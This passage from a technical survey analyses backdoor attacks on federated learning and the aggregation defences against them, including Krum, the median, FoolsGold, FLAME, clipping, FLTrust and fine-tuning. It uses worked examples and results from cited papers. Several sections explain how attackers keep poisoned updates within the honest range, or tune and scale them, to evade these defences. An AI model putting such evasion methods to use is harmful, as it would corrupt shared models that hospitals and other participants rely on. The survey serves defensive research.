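On the three easier datasets, most of the backdoors worked together, though less well than they did alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they made each other fail as the number of attackers grew. The first attacker's success rate fell from 93.6% alone to 54.2% with five attackers and 0.01% with eight. Main-task accuracy also fell, from 51.5% with one attacker to 38.3% with eight, so the attackers damaged the model even though their backdoors failed.

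Nguyen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results don't show that independent attackers help each other. The average success rate rose from 61% with one attacker to 77% with eight, and they conclude that CIFAR-10 becomes more vulnerable as attackers are added. But most of the later attackers had more effective triggers, which raised the average. The first attacker's success rate fell from 61% to 32% when two others joined, and was 56% with all eight.

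*Act in Collusion* reports a less favourable result for multiple backdoors. In its preliminary test on German traffic signs, three malicious clients each planted a different trigger with a different target label. When a new backdoor became effective, the success rate of an earlier one often dropped sharply, and the shared model could not retain all three.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. The three clients attacked in different rounds, whereas the eight attackers in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment reinforced their backdoors in every round. When Nguyen and colleagues instead had the attackers each send a single scaled-up update, spaced ten rounds apart, the results were much closer to those of the preliminary test. Each backdoor reached almost 100% in its own round and had nearly disappeared by the time the next attacker acted. A scaled-up update largely replaces the shared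 model with one attacker's model, and nothing in that attacker's data preserves the earlier backdoors.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the model had stopped working. Its main-task accuracy was 0.5%, which is what random guessing gives with 200 classes. One trigger, the last attacker's, appeared to survive with a success rate of 99.3%, but that doesn't show it would survive in a working model.

*Act in Collusion* also suggests that the sharp drops occur because the malicious updates pull the model in conflicting directions. It measures the cosine similarity of the changes to the network's last layer, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The three pairs of clients scored −0.11, −0.17 and −0.04. The paper calls this a severe conflict, but values this close to zero show slight opposition at most, which seems too weak to explain the drops by itself.

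The clients in the preliminary test all belong to one attacker, but they behave like independent attackers in that they do not train on each other's poisoned examples. In the paper's proposed remedy, each malicious client adds a few examples of the other clients' backdoors to its own training data, and the attacker gives the clients triggers that differ in colour channel and image frequency. The paper reports success rates above 80% for every backdoor with this method. A "no collusion" assumption would rule out the remedy, because it depends on sharing, but the interference between backdoors would remain.

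Nguyen and colleagues' experiments do not show how independent attackers would fare if the server selected clients at random. Eight attackers among 100 clients would then contribute an average of 0.8 poisoned updates per round, instead of eight. They would often take part in different rounds, so each backdoor would have to survive both the clean updates in between and the other attackers' updates.

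## Which defences depend on the number of malicious clients in a round?

A server that sees each update separately can compare the updates in a round and discard or shrink the outliers. How well this works often depends on how many of the updates are malicious. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLAME need a majority of honest clients. FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates resemble each other, so it cannot detect a lone malicious client. Clipping and FLTrust assess each update by itself, so extra malicious clients matter only because their effects add up.

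All of these defences replace or modify plain averaging, which has no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no fixed weighted sum of updates tolerates even one Byzantine client, meaning a client that may send anything. Such a client can cancel everyone else's contribution and substitute its own, as in the exact formula for model replacement. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean come from research that aims to make training converge despite Byzantine clients. But a backdoored model can also converge and do well on its main task, so guaranteeing convergence does not rule out a backdoor.

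### An example with ten updates

Suppose the server selects ten clients and the model has only two weights. The main task depends on the first weight and the backdoor depends on the second. Nine of the clients are honest, and their updates change the first weight by 2, 4 or 6 and the second by −2, 0 or 2, with one client for each combination. The average of these nine updates is (4, 0).

The attacker wants to raise the second weight, and has three options:

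- One outlier: a single malicious client sends (4, 100).
- One update in range: a single malicious client sends (3, 2), which raises the second weight no more than some honest clients do.
- Three updates in range: the attacker controls three clients, which all send (3, 2). They take the places of the single attacker and of the honest clients that sent (2, −2) and (6, 2), so the honest average is still (4, 0).

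Plain averaging raises the second weight by 10, 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. Without the attacker it would not move at all.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median looks at each weight separately and takes the middle value of the clients' changes, or the average of the two middle values if the number of clients is even. The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. It drops a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. For weight k, following *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), this is

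$$u_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)K}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

where $U_k$ is the set of values that remain.

In the example, the single outlier does not affect the median. The ten changes to the second weight are three of −2, three of 0, three of 2 and one of 100, so both middle values are 0. The trimmed mean with β = 0.1 drops one value at each end and gives 0.25. The result would be the same if the malicious client sent 2 instead of 100, so the attacker gains nothing by sending the larger value.

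Three malicious clients do better. If each sends the update (3, 2), the two middle values are 0 and 2, so the median rises to 1, compared with 0.6 under plain averaging. The median limits the effect of an extreme value, but a group of moderate values can still shift it.

The trimmed mean also depends on the server's choice of β, which is in effect a guess about the number of malicious clients. If three clients send (4, 100) and the server drops only one value at each end, two of the extreme values remain and the second weight rises by about 25. If the server drops three at each end, the weight rises by only 1. Once five of the ten clients are malicious, neither rule protects against extreme values.

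*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derives how the error of the trimmed mean grows with the share of malicious clients, q. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error is

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

where n is the number of examples per client. The term with q comes from the attacker, and the other is the ordinary error from having limited data. With one malicious client among ten, the attacker's term is about a third of the ordinary error, and with three the two are about equal. The median has an additional term of 1/n but needs weaker assumptions. These results suggest that one malicious client does little damage to overall training, but a backdoor may need only a small change in the right weights.

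### Krum

Krum adopts one client's update and discards all the others. The server first sets f, the number of malicious clients that it expects in the round. It then gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Krum scores each client's update and applies the one with the lowest score to the shared model. Its guarantee requires 2f + 2 < K, where f is the number of malicious clients in a round and K is the total number of clients in that round, so with ten clients per round f can be at most three. Multi-Krum averages several updates with low scores.

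With one malicious client in the example and f = 1, each score is the sum of seven squared distances. The honest update in the centre, (4, 0), scores 37 and the malicious update, (3, 2), scores 51, so Krum correctly rejects the malicious one. It would also reject an outlier at (4, 100), whose score would be far higher.

With three malicious clients and f = 3, each score is the sum of only five squared distances. Each malicious update has two identical copies at distance zero, so only three of its five distances are to honest updates. Its score is 7 and the best honest score is 11, so Krum selects the malicious update. The second weight rises by 2, more than three times as much as under plain averaging, because Krum does not average the selected update with honest ones.

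The same thing can happen in a model with millions of weights. Suppose all honest updates are at distance d from each other and at distance r from every malicious one. With f = 3, an honest update scores 5d² and each of three identical malicious updates scores 3r². Krum selects a malicious update if r is less than about 1.29d, so the malicious updates can be further from the honest ones than the honest ones are from each other. A lone malicious update scores 5r² and is selected only if r is less than d. An attacker can do this by keeping its update small or close to the average, which is how a lone malicious client got its update selected by Krum in most rounds of Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments.

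Setting f high as a precaution can backfire. If the server uses f = 3 in the example when only one client is malicious, the malicious update ties with two honest ones at 21. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a more general version of this trade-off for a slightly adapted Krum. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{K-2f}\right)$$

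times the average squared distance of honest updates from their own average. With ten clients, κ is 6.75 for f = 1 and 10.5 for f = 3. Even for f = 0 it is 6, whereas plain averaging would have no error at all. A related change to Multi-Krum, in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), raises the largest permitted f from three to four with ten clients.

*XMAM* (Zhang, Hei and colleagues, 2022) points out that Krum assumes the server knows f, the number of malicious clients, in each round, which it cannot know when clients are selected at random. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten, setting f = 1 is too low in 26% of rounds. Even f = 3 is too low in about 0.8% of rounds, and the chance that this happens at least once in 100 rounds is about 56%. If a threat model assumes at most one malicious client per round, f = 1 is always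 enough.

### FoolsGold

Unlike Krum, which favours updates that resemble each other, FoolsGold penalises them. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold as a defence against sybils, on the premise that sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients with different data.

FoolsGold measures the cosine similarity between clients' accumulated updates, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. It gives each client a weight of roughly one minus its highest similarity to any other client. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes two further adjustments. A "pardoning" step reduces the penalty for honest clients that resemble a sybil, and the server then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1. The rescaling assumes that at least one client is honest.

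The example with two weights can't illustrate this, because three of its honest updates, (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0), point in exactly the same direction. Suppose instead that the model has many weights and that the updates of any two honest clients have a similarity of 0.2. Three identical malicious updates have a similarity of 1 with each other, so FoolsGold gives them a weight of zero. But a lone malicious client whose update also has a similarity of 0.2 with everyone else's gets full weight, even if the update is a hundred times too long, because FoolsGold ignores length.

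FoolsGold doesn't require the server to estimate the number of sybils, and the original paper reports that it works even when sybils outnumber honest clients, which no rule based on an honest majority could do. Against a lone attacker, however, FoolsGold amounts to averaging with extra penalties for honest clients.

If two honest hospitals have similar patients and their updates have a similarity of 0.8, FoolsGold gives each at most a quarter of the other clients' weight. It therefore works best when honest clients have very different data. In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) tested FoolsGold with ten clients that all took part in every round. Backdoor accuracy was 20% with uneven data and 69% with evenly divided data.

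### FLAME

*FLAME* (2021) combines clustering, clipping and noise:

1. The server measures the cosine distance between every pair of submitted models and groups them into clusters. It keeps the largest group and excludes the rest.
2. It calculates the length of every update in the round and takes the median, $S_t$. It shortens any remaining update that is longer than this.
3. It averages the updates and adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of $\lambda S_t$. The factor λ comes from differential privacy.

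In the example, (4, 100) points in a very different direction from the honest updates, so clustering should exclude it. An update of (3, 2) points between two honest updates, so it should pass the clustering step. The median length in that round is about 4.2. The malicious update is shorter, at 3.6, so FLAME leaves it unchanged but shortens five honest updates.

Malicious clients that form their own small cluster gain nothing from resembling each other, because FLAME excludes minority clusters. If they made up more than half of the round, FLAME would keep their cluster, and they would control the median update length. Below that number, the attack's success depends mainly on whether their updates fall within the honest cluster.

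### Clipping and noise

Clipping alone involves no comparison between clients. The server shortens every update longer than a fixed limit L and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$\Delta_i' = \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1, \lVert \Delta_i \rVert / L)}$$

The longest honest update in the example is about 6.3 long, so a limit of 7 doesn't change any of the honest updates. It shortens (4, 100) enough that the second weight rises by 0.7 instead of 10. The update (3, 2) is well within the limit, so it has its full effect.

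With equal weights, one clipped update can move the shared model by a distance of at most L/K. If a client takes part A times, its updates can move the model by at most

$$\frac{A L}{K}$$

in total. For a lone client with five appearances and ten clients per round, the bound is L/2. One malicious client in each of 50 rounds could move the model by up to 5L, ten times as much. Five malicious clients in one round have the same bound as one client in five rounds, so the limit depends on the total number of poisoned updates and not on how many arrive together. It covers only the direct effect of those updates. Honest clients then train from the altered model, which may undo the change or extend it.

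*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested clipping on its handwritten-digit task, with one malicious client among 30 in every round. The attacker knew the length limit and trained an update that stayed within it even after boosting. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to each weight at the limit of 5 weakened the attack further without much harm to the main task. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but the figure caption gives it as the standard deviation, and the noise would be about six times as large if the text is correct.

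Clipping updates to a length of 3 still worked against about 113 times as many poisoned updates as a lone client in this task would send under random selection. This is strong evidence that clipping can stop a lone attacker on this task, but the task favours the defence because honest clients may hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits. *RoFL* found that an attacker present in every round could eventually plant a backdoor on rare inputs even when update length was limited.

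### Comparison with a trusted update

With *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset and trains on it to produce its own update, $\Delta_0$. It gives each client a trust score based on how closely the client's update points in the same direction:

$$\tau_i = \max\left(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\right)$$

It then rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights. Boosting an update has no effect, and a client whose update points away from the server's gets a weight of zero.

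The server doesn't need an honest majority to calculate the scores, and *FLTrust* reports good results against a large fraction of malicious clients. However, the combined weight of malicious clients still grows with their number. A lone malicious client can also gain influence if honest clients score badly. For example, if nine honest clients have unusual data and score 0.2 each, a malicious client that scores 0.8 has 31% of the total weight instead of the 10% it would have with equal weights.

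If the server's update is (4, 0), the rise in the second weight in the example is small for an outlier but about the same as under plain averaging for an update in range. The results for all the rules are:

| Rule | One outlier | One update in range | Three identical updates in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
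| Krum, f set correctly | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| FoolsGold, with the larger model | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| FLAME, before noise | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Clipping, limit of 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| FLTrust | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Every rule except FoolsGold greatly reduces the effect of one outlier, but gives the attacker at least as much influence as plain averaging does when three malicious updates stay within the range of the honest ones. The exact numbers depend on the honest updates chosen for the example, but the results show that a test with a single, heavily boosted update can't predict how a defence handles a group that keeps its updates in range.

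### Rounds without a malicious client

A lone attacker is absent from most rounds. The defence still runs in those rounds, and any update it discards or shrinks comes from an honest client.

Over 50 rounds with ten clients each, the server receives 500 updates, of which a lone attacker sends about five. Krum uses only one update per round, so it discards 450 of the 500, at least 445 of them honest. A trimmed mean with β = 0.1 drops a fifth of the values for every weight. FLAME shortens up to half of the updates, because no more than half can be longer than the median. Of these defences, clipping at a fixed limit interferes least with honest updates if the limit is above the length of most of them.

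The median, the trimmed mean and Krum harm clients with unusual data the most. If the outlier (4, 100) comes from an honest hospital that treats a rare disease, these defences discard its change to the second weight just as they would an attacker's, so the shared model learns little about the disease.

Some clustering methods make this worse by always dividing the updates into two groups and keeping the larger one. In a round with no malicious clients, they discard only honest clients' updates. *XMAM* therefore uses a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection and adds that malicious clients may form the larger group when there are many of them.

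The measured cost in overall accuracy is often small. Zhang, Hei and colleagues trained models with no malicious clients, using 200 clients with uneven data and 30 per round. Clipping and Multi-Krum performed about as well as plain averaging, but Krum had a higher and less stable error rate. Obioma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with evenly divided data, and also measured backdoor accuracy with 10% of clients malicious:

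| Defence | Main-task accuracy with no attack | Average backdoor accuracy over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 93% |
| Multi-Krum | 87.1% | 87% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 76% |
| FLAME | 87.9% | 15% |
| FLTrust | 88.4% | 11% |

Of these four defences, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold reduced accuracy the most and offered the least protection. When data is evenly divided among clients, most defences should reduce accuracy only slightly, because no client's data is unusual. FoolsGold is the exception because it penalises clients for sending similar updates.

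Average accuracy can also change little when a few clients suffer a serious loss. If 2% of test images come from an unusual group and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. None of these figures shows accuracy separately for clients with unusual data.

A less accurate model can also make a defence look better than it is. In experiments by Zhang, Hei and colleagues, the attacker wanted the model to label green cars as birds, and a clean model did this for about 29% of them. The rate was lower with Krum, which they attribute to poorer training rather than better protection.

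### One malicious client against coalitions

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tested defences against both a lone attacker and large groups. The model was trained to recognise handwritten digits, and the attacker wanted it to read 4s as 7s. In a first test with ten clients that all took part in every round, one malicious client had significant success only when it multiplied its update by at least ten.

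The next experiment used 1,000 clients, with ten selected at random in each of 100 rounds, and compared four defences. One discarded updates far from the average, and another discarded updates that reduced accuracy on the server's test set. The other two were the median and Krum.

| Malicious clients | Average per round | Boost | No defence | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | Weak backdoor that lasts a few rounds | Success close to zero with all four |
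| 100 (10%) | 1 | 2 | Attack succeeds | Not tested |
| 200 (20%) | 2 | 2 | Attack succeeds | Distance check worst, other three good |
| 300 (30%) | 3 | 2 | Attack succeeds | Not tested |
| 400 (40%) | 4 | 2 | Attack succeeds | Distance check and median poor, accuracy check and Krum good |

The results for the lone attacker are little help in judging the defences, because the attack had almost no effect even without one. Over 100 rounds, a single client among 1,000 would be selected once on average, and has a 37% chance of never being selected. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that a single malicious client has little or no effect in very large systems, though they warn that this may not apply to other tasks. The conclusion is reasonable for an attacker with one chance and this method, but it doesn't cover attacks designed for clients that are rarely selected.

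The coalition tests also changed several things at once. Compared with the lone attacker, the 20% coalition sent 200 times as many malicious updates per round, each with a fifth of the boost, for 40 times as much boosted weight in total. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of having two malicious clients in the same round from the effect of attacking in nearly every round.

The comparison between 20% and 40% is more informative because only the number of malicious clients changed. The median did well at 20% and badly at 40%, as the worked example suggests. When 40% of clients are malicious, about 37% of rounds contain at least five malicious clients out of ten, which is enough to control at least one of the two middle values.

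Krum's success with 40% malicious clients is more surprising. Its guarantee holds for at most three malicious clients out of ten, and about 62% of rounds would exceed that number. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and these attackers were far from it. They doubled their updates and made no special effort to imitate honest clients. Attackers who design their updates to pass Krum can do much better.

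### Numbers in recent defence papers

Recent work on defences makes quite different assumptions about how many malicious clients a round contains:

| Work | Clients selected per round | Malicious clients assumed | Malicious clients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FAROS* (2026) | 20 of 200 | Fewer than half of each round, so at most 9 | Not stated; takes its attack settings from an earlier defence, Scope |
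| Obioma and colleagues (2025) | 10 of 100 in the main tests | Fewer than half of all clients | 10% of clients, giving 0 to 4 per round and an average of about 1 |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) | All clients | Unknown number that changes from round to round | Low and high shares, in attacks meant to ruin the model rather than plant a backdoor |
| Dao and colleagues (2025), a benchmark | 10 of 100 on CIFAR-10 | 10% of all clients | Mostly random selection, an average of 1 per round |

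The number of malicious clients matters for *FAROS* because the defence selects clients by similarity. It picks a core group whose updates are closest to all the others, averages that group's updates and keeps a fixed number of clients nearest to the average. Identical malicious updates therefore make each other somewhat more likely to be kept, as they do under Krum. Because the number kept is fixed, the server can discard honest clients even when nobody is attacking. *FAROS* reports attack success rates below 4% against three attacks, but it is unclear whether the tests used one malicious client per round or nine. Several of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. For Multi-Krum against constrain-and-scale on CIFAR-10, for example, the table gives 26.76% and the text gives 46.76%.

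FeRA, a defence by Obioma and colleagues, multiplies the updates of suspicious clients by 0.1 instead of discarding them, so an honest client flagged by mistake keeps some influence. One of its two filters flags a client only if its internal representations vary unusually little, its model is poorly aligned with the shared one, and it closely resembles another client in the round. The last condition is a sign of collusion. A lone malicious client has no partner to resemble, so it may escape this filter, although the other filter can catch it if it inflates its update.

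FeRA's thresholds also depend on rank. A client must be in the lower half on the first two measures and the top 40% on similarity. If the three measures were unrelated, about one client in every ten in each round would meet all the conditions, whether or not anyone was attacking.

In their main tests, Obioma and colleagues make ten of 100 clients malicious. This gives an average of one malicious client per round, but some rounds contain none and others several. They limit malicious clients to 40% of a round, though a random draw would exceed that limit less than once in 1,000 rounds. Their results therefore apply to a group of malicious clients that are sometimes selected for the same round and may share updates, not to M = 1.

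Zhang, Yang and colleagues deal most directly with a changing number of malicious clients. Their malicious clients decide independently in each round whether to attack, so a round may contain no poisoned updates or many. The server must know in advance that at least two clients are honest, and it uses the distance between two of them to set how close updates must be to count as one cluster. A lone malicious update is likely to fall outside the main cluster, but so is an update from an honest client with unusual data. The method therefore keeps isolated updates at first, generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, and clusters again. The server then keeps the updates that the artificial points connect to the cluster and discards the rest.

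## Do the same defences hold if the attacker can do or knows more?

A defence that stops one malicious client may have been tested only against an unsophisticated attack. Two sets of experiments test defences against one or a few malicious clients that have more control over the update or more knowledge of the server.

### Three attacks on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* compares three attacks that each try to make the model mislabel "edge cases", inputs that a person would find easy but that hardly ever occur in the training data. The attacker doesn't need to add a trigger to these inputs. On CIFAR-10, they are photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker labels as trucks. In a task that sorts tweets into positive and negative, they are positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, which the attacker labels as negative.

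The attacks differ in what the malicious client controls:

- Poisoned data only: the client adds mislabelled rare examples to its data and trains exactly as honest clients do.
- Constrained update: the client also controls its training, and keeps its model within a chosen distance of the shared model so that the update is not suspiciously long.
- Constrained and scaled update: the client stays within a much shorter distance and then scales up the update, as in model replacement. The attacker must also estimate how much data the round's clients hold in total.

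In the main tests of defences, one malicious client takes part in every tenth round for 500 rounds and so submits 50 poisoned updates. If clients were selected at random, a lone attacker would submit an average of 25 on CIFAR-10 and fewer than three on the tweets. The simulations also start from partly trained models, which are about 78% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 75% on the tweets, so the attacker avoids the early rounds, when backdoors fade fastest.

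The results on these two tasks were:

| Defence | Poisoned data only | Constrained update | Constrained and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| RFA | Succeeds, but more slowly | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | Fails on CIFAR-10, succeeds on tweets | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Krum | Fails | Succeeds | Not tested |

RFA replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The researchers did not scale updates against Krum. It applies the update it selects without averaging it with others, so scaling would add nothing.

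Krum and, on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum stopped the weakest attacker, who could only change the client's data, but failed against one with more control over the client. These two rules tend to reject the long updates that training on poisoned data usually produces, but they can accept an update that the attacker has constrained to resemble an honest one. Clipping and RFA failed even against the weakest attacker.

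Data poisoning failed in the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and *Attack of the Tails* attributes such failures to using too few rare examples. Its own attacker has 784 training images of Southwest planes (196 photographs and their rotated copies), while an average client in the CIFAR-10 task holds 250 images in total. The attack works best when no other client has such images. When about 2% of honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack was weaker but still fairly effective.

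The constrained attacks needed tuning for each defence. On CIFAR-10, a distance that worked against clipping failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, so the researchers looked for smaller distances that would get past those defences. They call these attacks "white-box", meaning that the attacker can send any update, but in effect the attacker must also know the defence or be able to test against it beforehand. A client that the server selects only a few times could not find the right distance by trial and error during training.

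Krum and Multi-Krum also rejected honest clients with rare data. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of them. Multi-Krum accepted their updates only when several of these clients appeared in the same round.

Adding random noise to the shared model also suppressed the backdoor, although the paper's introduction lists noise among the defences its attacks can withstand. The noise reduced main-task accuracy, and at higher levels it reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes even more.

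### Why a short update can carry a backdoor

*Attack of the Tails* also gives a theoretical reason why limiting the size of updates may not be enough. Suppose a clean model is vulnerable to adversarial examples, so that a change of size at most ε to each rare input would make it give the attacker's label. The theorem states that the attacker can then get the same labels on the unaltered inputs by changing the weights of a single layer, without affecting the outputs on ordinary training examples. The size of the necessary change is at most

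$$\lVert W_l - W'_l \rVert \leq \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{E}}{\rho_l}$$

where $W_l$ and $W'_l$ are the layer's weights before and after the change, and E is the number of rare inputs. The quantity $\rho_l$ is small when the layer responds to different examples in nearly the same way, which makes them harder to separate. If ε is 0.1, E is 100 and $\rho_l$ is 2, a change of size 0.5 is enough.

The proof covers fully connected networks in which the layer's responses to all the examples are linearly independent. This requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, which is demanding for a dataset of 50,000 images. The theorem therefore explains how a small change could plant a backdoor, but it does not reliably estimate how large that change must be in a real model. In the experiments, backdoors were easier to plant in wider networks than in narrower ones, which fits the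 general idea that spare capacity helps the attacker.

A second result is that checking whether a finished model gives the correct label on every possible input is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for every model is unlikely to exist. A particular backdoor may still be easy to find, because NP-hardness describes the hardest cases.

### An attacker who sees the honest updates

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker much more knowledge. The attacker sees every honest update before sending its own and knows the server's defence, including its settings. To attack an aggregation rule, the attacker looks for the largest update towards the backdoor that the defence will still accept.

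The CIFAR-10 experiments have 20 clients with evenly divided data. In the first version of the paper, one, two, four or eight of them are malicious, and an attack counts as successful if the backdoor works on more than 50% of images. A later revision adds FLAME and Multi-Metrics, which judges updates by several measures at once. The smallest numbers of malicious clients that broke each defence were:

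| Defence | Malicious clients needed, out of 20 | Attack success rate with that number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% |
| Krum | 1 | 96.9% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | Above 50% |

The first four success rates come from the first version and are averages over three runs with a small patch as the trigger. The figure for FLAME is only just above the threshold, and two clients would not have defeated it if the threshold had been 60%. Even so, Fenaux and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that used nine malicious clients out of 20 to defeat FLAME, so better-informed attackers may need far fewer clients.

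Knowing more did not always make up for having only one malicious client. Median-of-means averages updates within random groups of clients, then takes the median of the group averages for each weight. The attack's success rate was 5.9% with one malicious client, even though the attacker could see everything, and almost 100% with two.

Unlike the lone attacker described earlier, the single malicious client in this table sees the other clients' current updates. It also takes part in every round, because the server selects all 20 clients each time.

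Even without the extra knowledge, one client among 20 has five times the expected total weight of one among 100 under plain averaging.

### Which results need the extra knowledge?

Without a defence, the attacker has no rule to get around, so it does not need to see the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues say that an attacker facing clipping or median-of-means needs to know the rule but not the other clients' updates. With clipping, this means knowing the length limit, which some servers send to every client and which a client can sometimes estimate. The attack's success against clipping therefore depends less on privileged information than the threat model implies.

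The attack on Krum uses the honest clients' updates, and with one malicious client, Krum selected the malicious update in every round. But Krum can also fail against an attacker who doesn't see those updates. In experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues, the malicious client could only estimate the others' updates, yet Krum selected its update in most rounds. The constrained attack in *Attack of the Tails* also passed Krum, although the attacker took part only once in ten rounds.

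The 20-client experiment does not test what happens when the attacker is absent from some rounds. Krum selected the attacker's update in every round, so no honest client's update was ever applied to the shared model. If the malicious client took part in one round out of ten, Krum would apply an honest update in the other nine, and those updates might erase the backdoor.

Krum would have looked reliable if tested only against a cruder attack. In a separate test by Fenaux and colleagues, ordinary poisoning with the same kind of patch had a success rate of only 3% against Krum. Main-task accuracy was 70% in that test and 80% in the informed attack by one client. The informed attack raised accuracy because its update included part of the honest average, whereas Krum would otherwise have applied one client's update. Monitoring only for falling accuracy would therefore not have detected the informed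 attack.

### Large and small deviations

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by the deviation δ, which they define as the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest update in a round. Krum, clipping and median-of-means work against large deviations because they reject or limit updates far from the honest ones, so an attacker can evade them by keeping δ small.

A different kind of defence works against small deviations. After federated training ends, the server fine-tunes the shared model on its own clean images. This can remove a weakly planted backdoor but often fails against a strong one. Fenaux and colleagues use a version that varies the learning rate and limits the size of each training step.

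Their argument for combining the two is that aggregation should stop any attack with a deviation above some value $\delta_1$, and fine-tuning should remove any backdoor with a deviation below some value $\delta_2$. An attack can then succeed only if

$$\delta_2 \leq \delta \leq \delta_1$$

If $\delta_2$ is greater than $\delta_1$, no such deviation exists and every attack fails. Fenaux and colleagues claim that, with the right parameters, such a combination must succeed against any attack. But their argument does not give those parameters or prove that the gap closes for a real model. The evidence that it does is experimental.

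The success rates after fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, again with a patch as the trigger, were:

| Defence during training | 1 malicious client | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 94% | 92% | 99% |
| Norm clipping | 17% | 40% | 68% | 84% |
| Median-of-means | 5% | 85% | 97% | 91% |
| Krum | 12% | 11% | 19% | 36% |

Krum and fine-tuning each failed alone against one malicious client, but together they kept the attack's success rate below 50% with up to eight. The rate also stayed below 50% with a second type of trigger, with unevenly divided data and on handwritten digits. In the revised version, three of the six combinations tested held against up to eight malicious clients, while two to four clients broke the other three. "Never beaten" is therefore true only of particular combinations, not of pairing two kinds of defence in general.

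The clipping results also suggest that the number of malicious clients matters, but δ compares averages and so does not directly count them. After clipping and fine-tuning, the success rate rose steadily from 17% with one malicious client to 84% with eight. Several acceptable updates can together create a backdoor that fine-tuning no longer removes, and one client's updates might do the same over enough rounds.

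The threshold matters here as well, because a defence counts as successful even when the backdoor still works on 36% of images. The claim also describes averages. When the server had only 100 clean images, the backdoor's average success rate over five runs stayed below 50%, but one run reached 68%.

The attack may also not have been the hardest one for the combination to stop. Fenaux and colleagues argue that it was, because it sends the largest update that Krum will accept and larger deviations are harder for fine-tuning to remove. But an attacker could send a smaller update to make the backdoor more resistant to fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues tested Forget-Me-Not, an attack built to resist fine-tuning, with eight malicious clients and no other defence. Fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 96% to 36%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out an attack designed against both Krum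 and fine-tuning.

Another combination shows how sorting attacks by deviation differs from sorting them by the number of clients. It uses FoolsGold against sybils and Krum against a single attacker, so in theory it should cover any number of malicious clients. Fenaux and colleagues object that one client can already defeat Krum, and adding FoolsGold doesn't help against that client.

### The clean dataset

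Fine-tuning requires the server to have clean data that resembles the clients' data. In the main test, the server has 2,000 images, which is 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set and nearly as many as the 2,400 held by each of the 20 clients. With 500 images, Krum and fine-tuning still stopped every attack, but fine-tuning lowered main-task accuracy by about 10 to 18 percentage points. With 2,000 images, it lowered accuracy by at most about four points and in one case raised it.

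On the handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's 2,400 clean images reached 94.7% accuracy, while the federated model with the combined defence reached at least 97.4%. Federated training still helped, but a server with enough clean data for a good defence may also have enough to train a fairly good model of its own. Servers with no clean data, the case Dao and colleagues assume, cannot use this defence.

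### Worst-case and limited attackers

One reason to assume a very strong attacker is that a guarantee against every attack by that attacker also covers any weaker attacker whose abilities are a subset of the stronger one's. A defender with such a guarantee doesn't need to know whether the real attacker can see the honest updates.

This reasoning applies fully to proofs, but an experiment tests only the attacks that researchers thought of, so a defence that survives them may still fail against another attack, possibly a simpler one. The FLAME result shows how much weaker a defence can look when someone tries a better attack.

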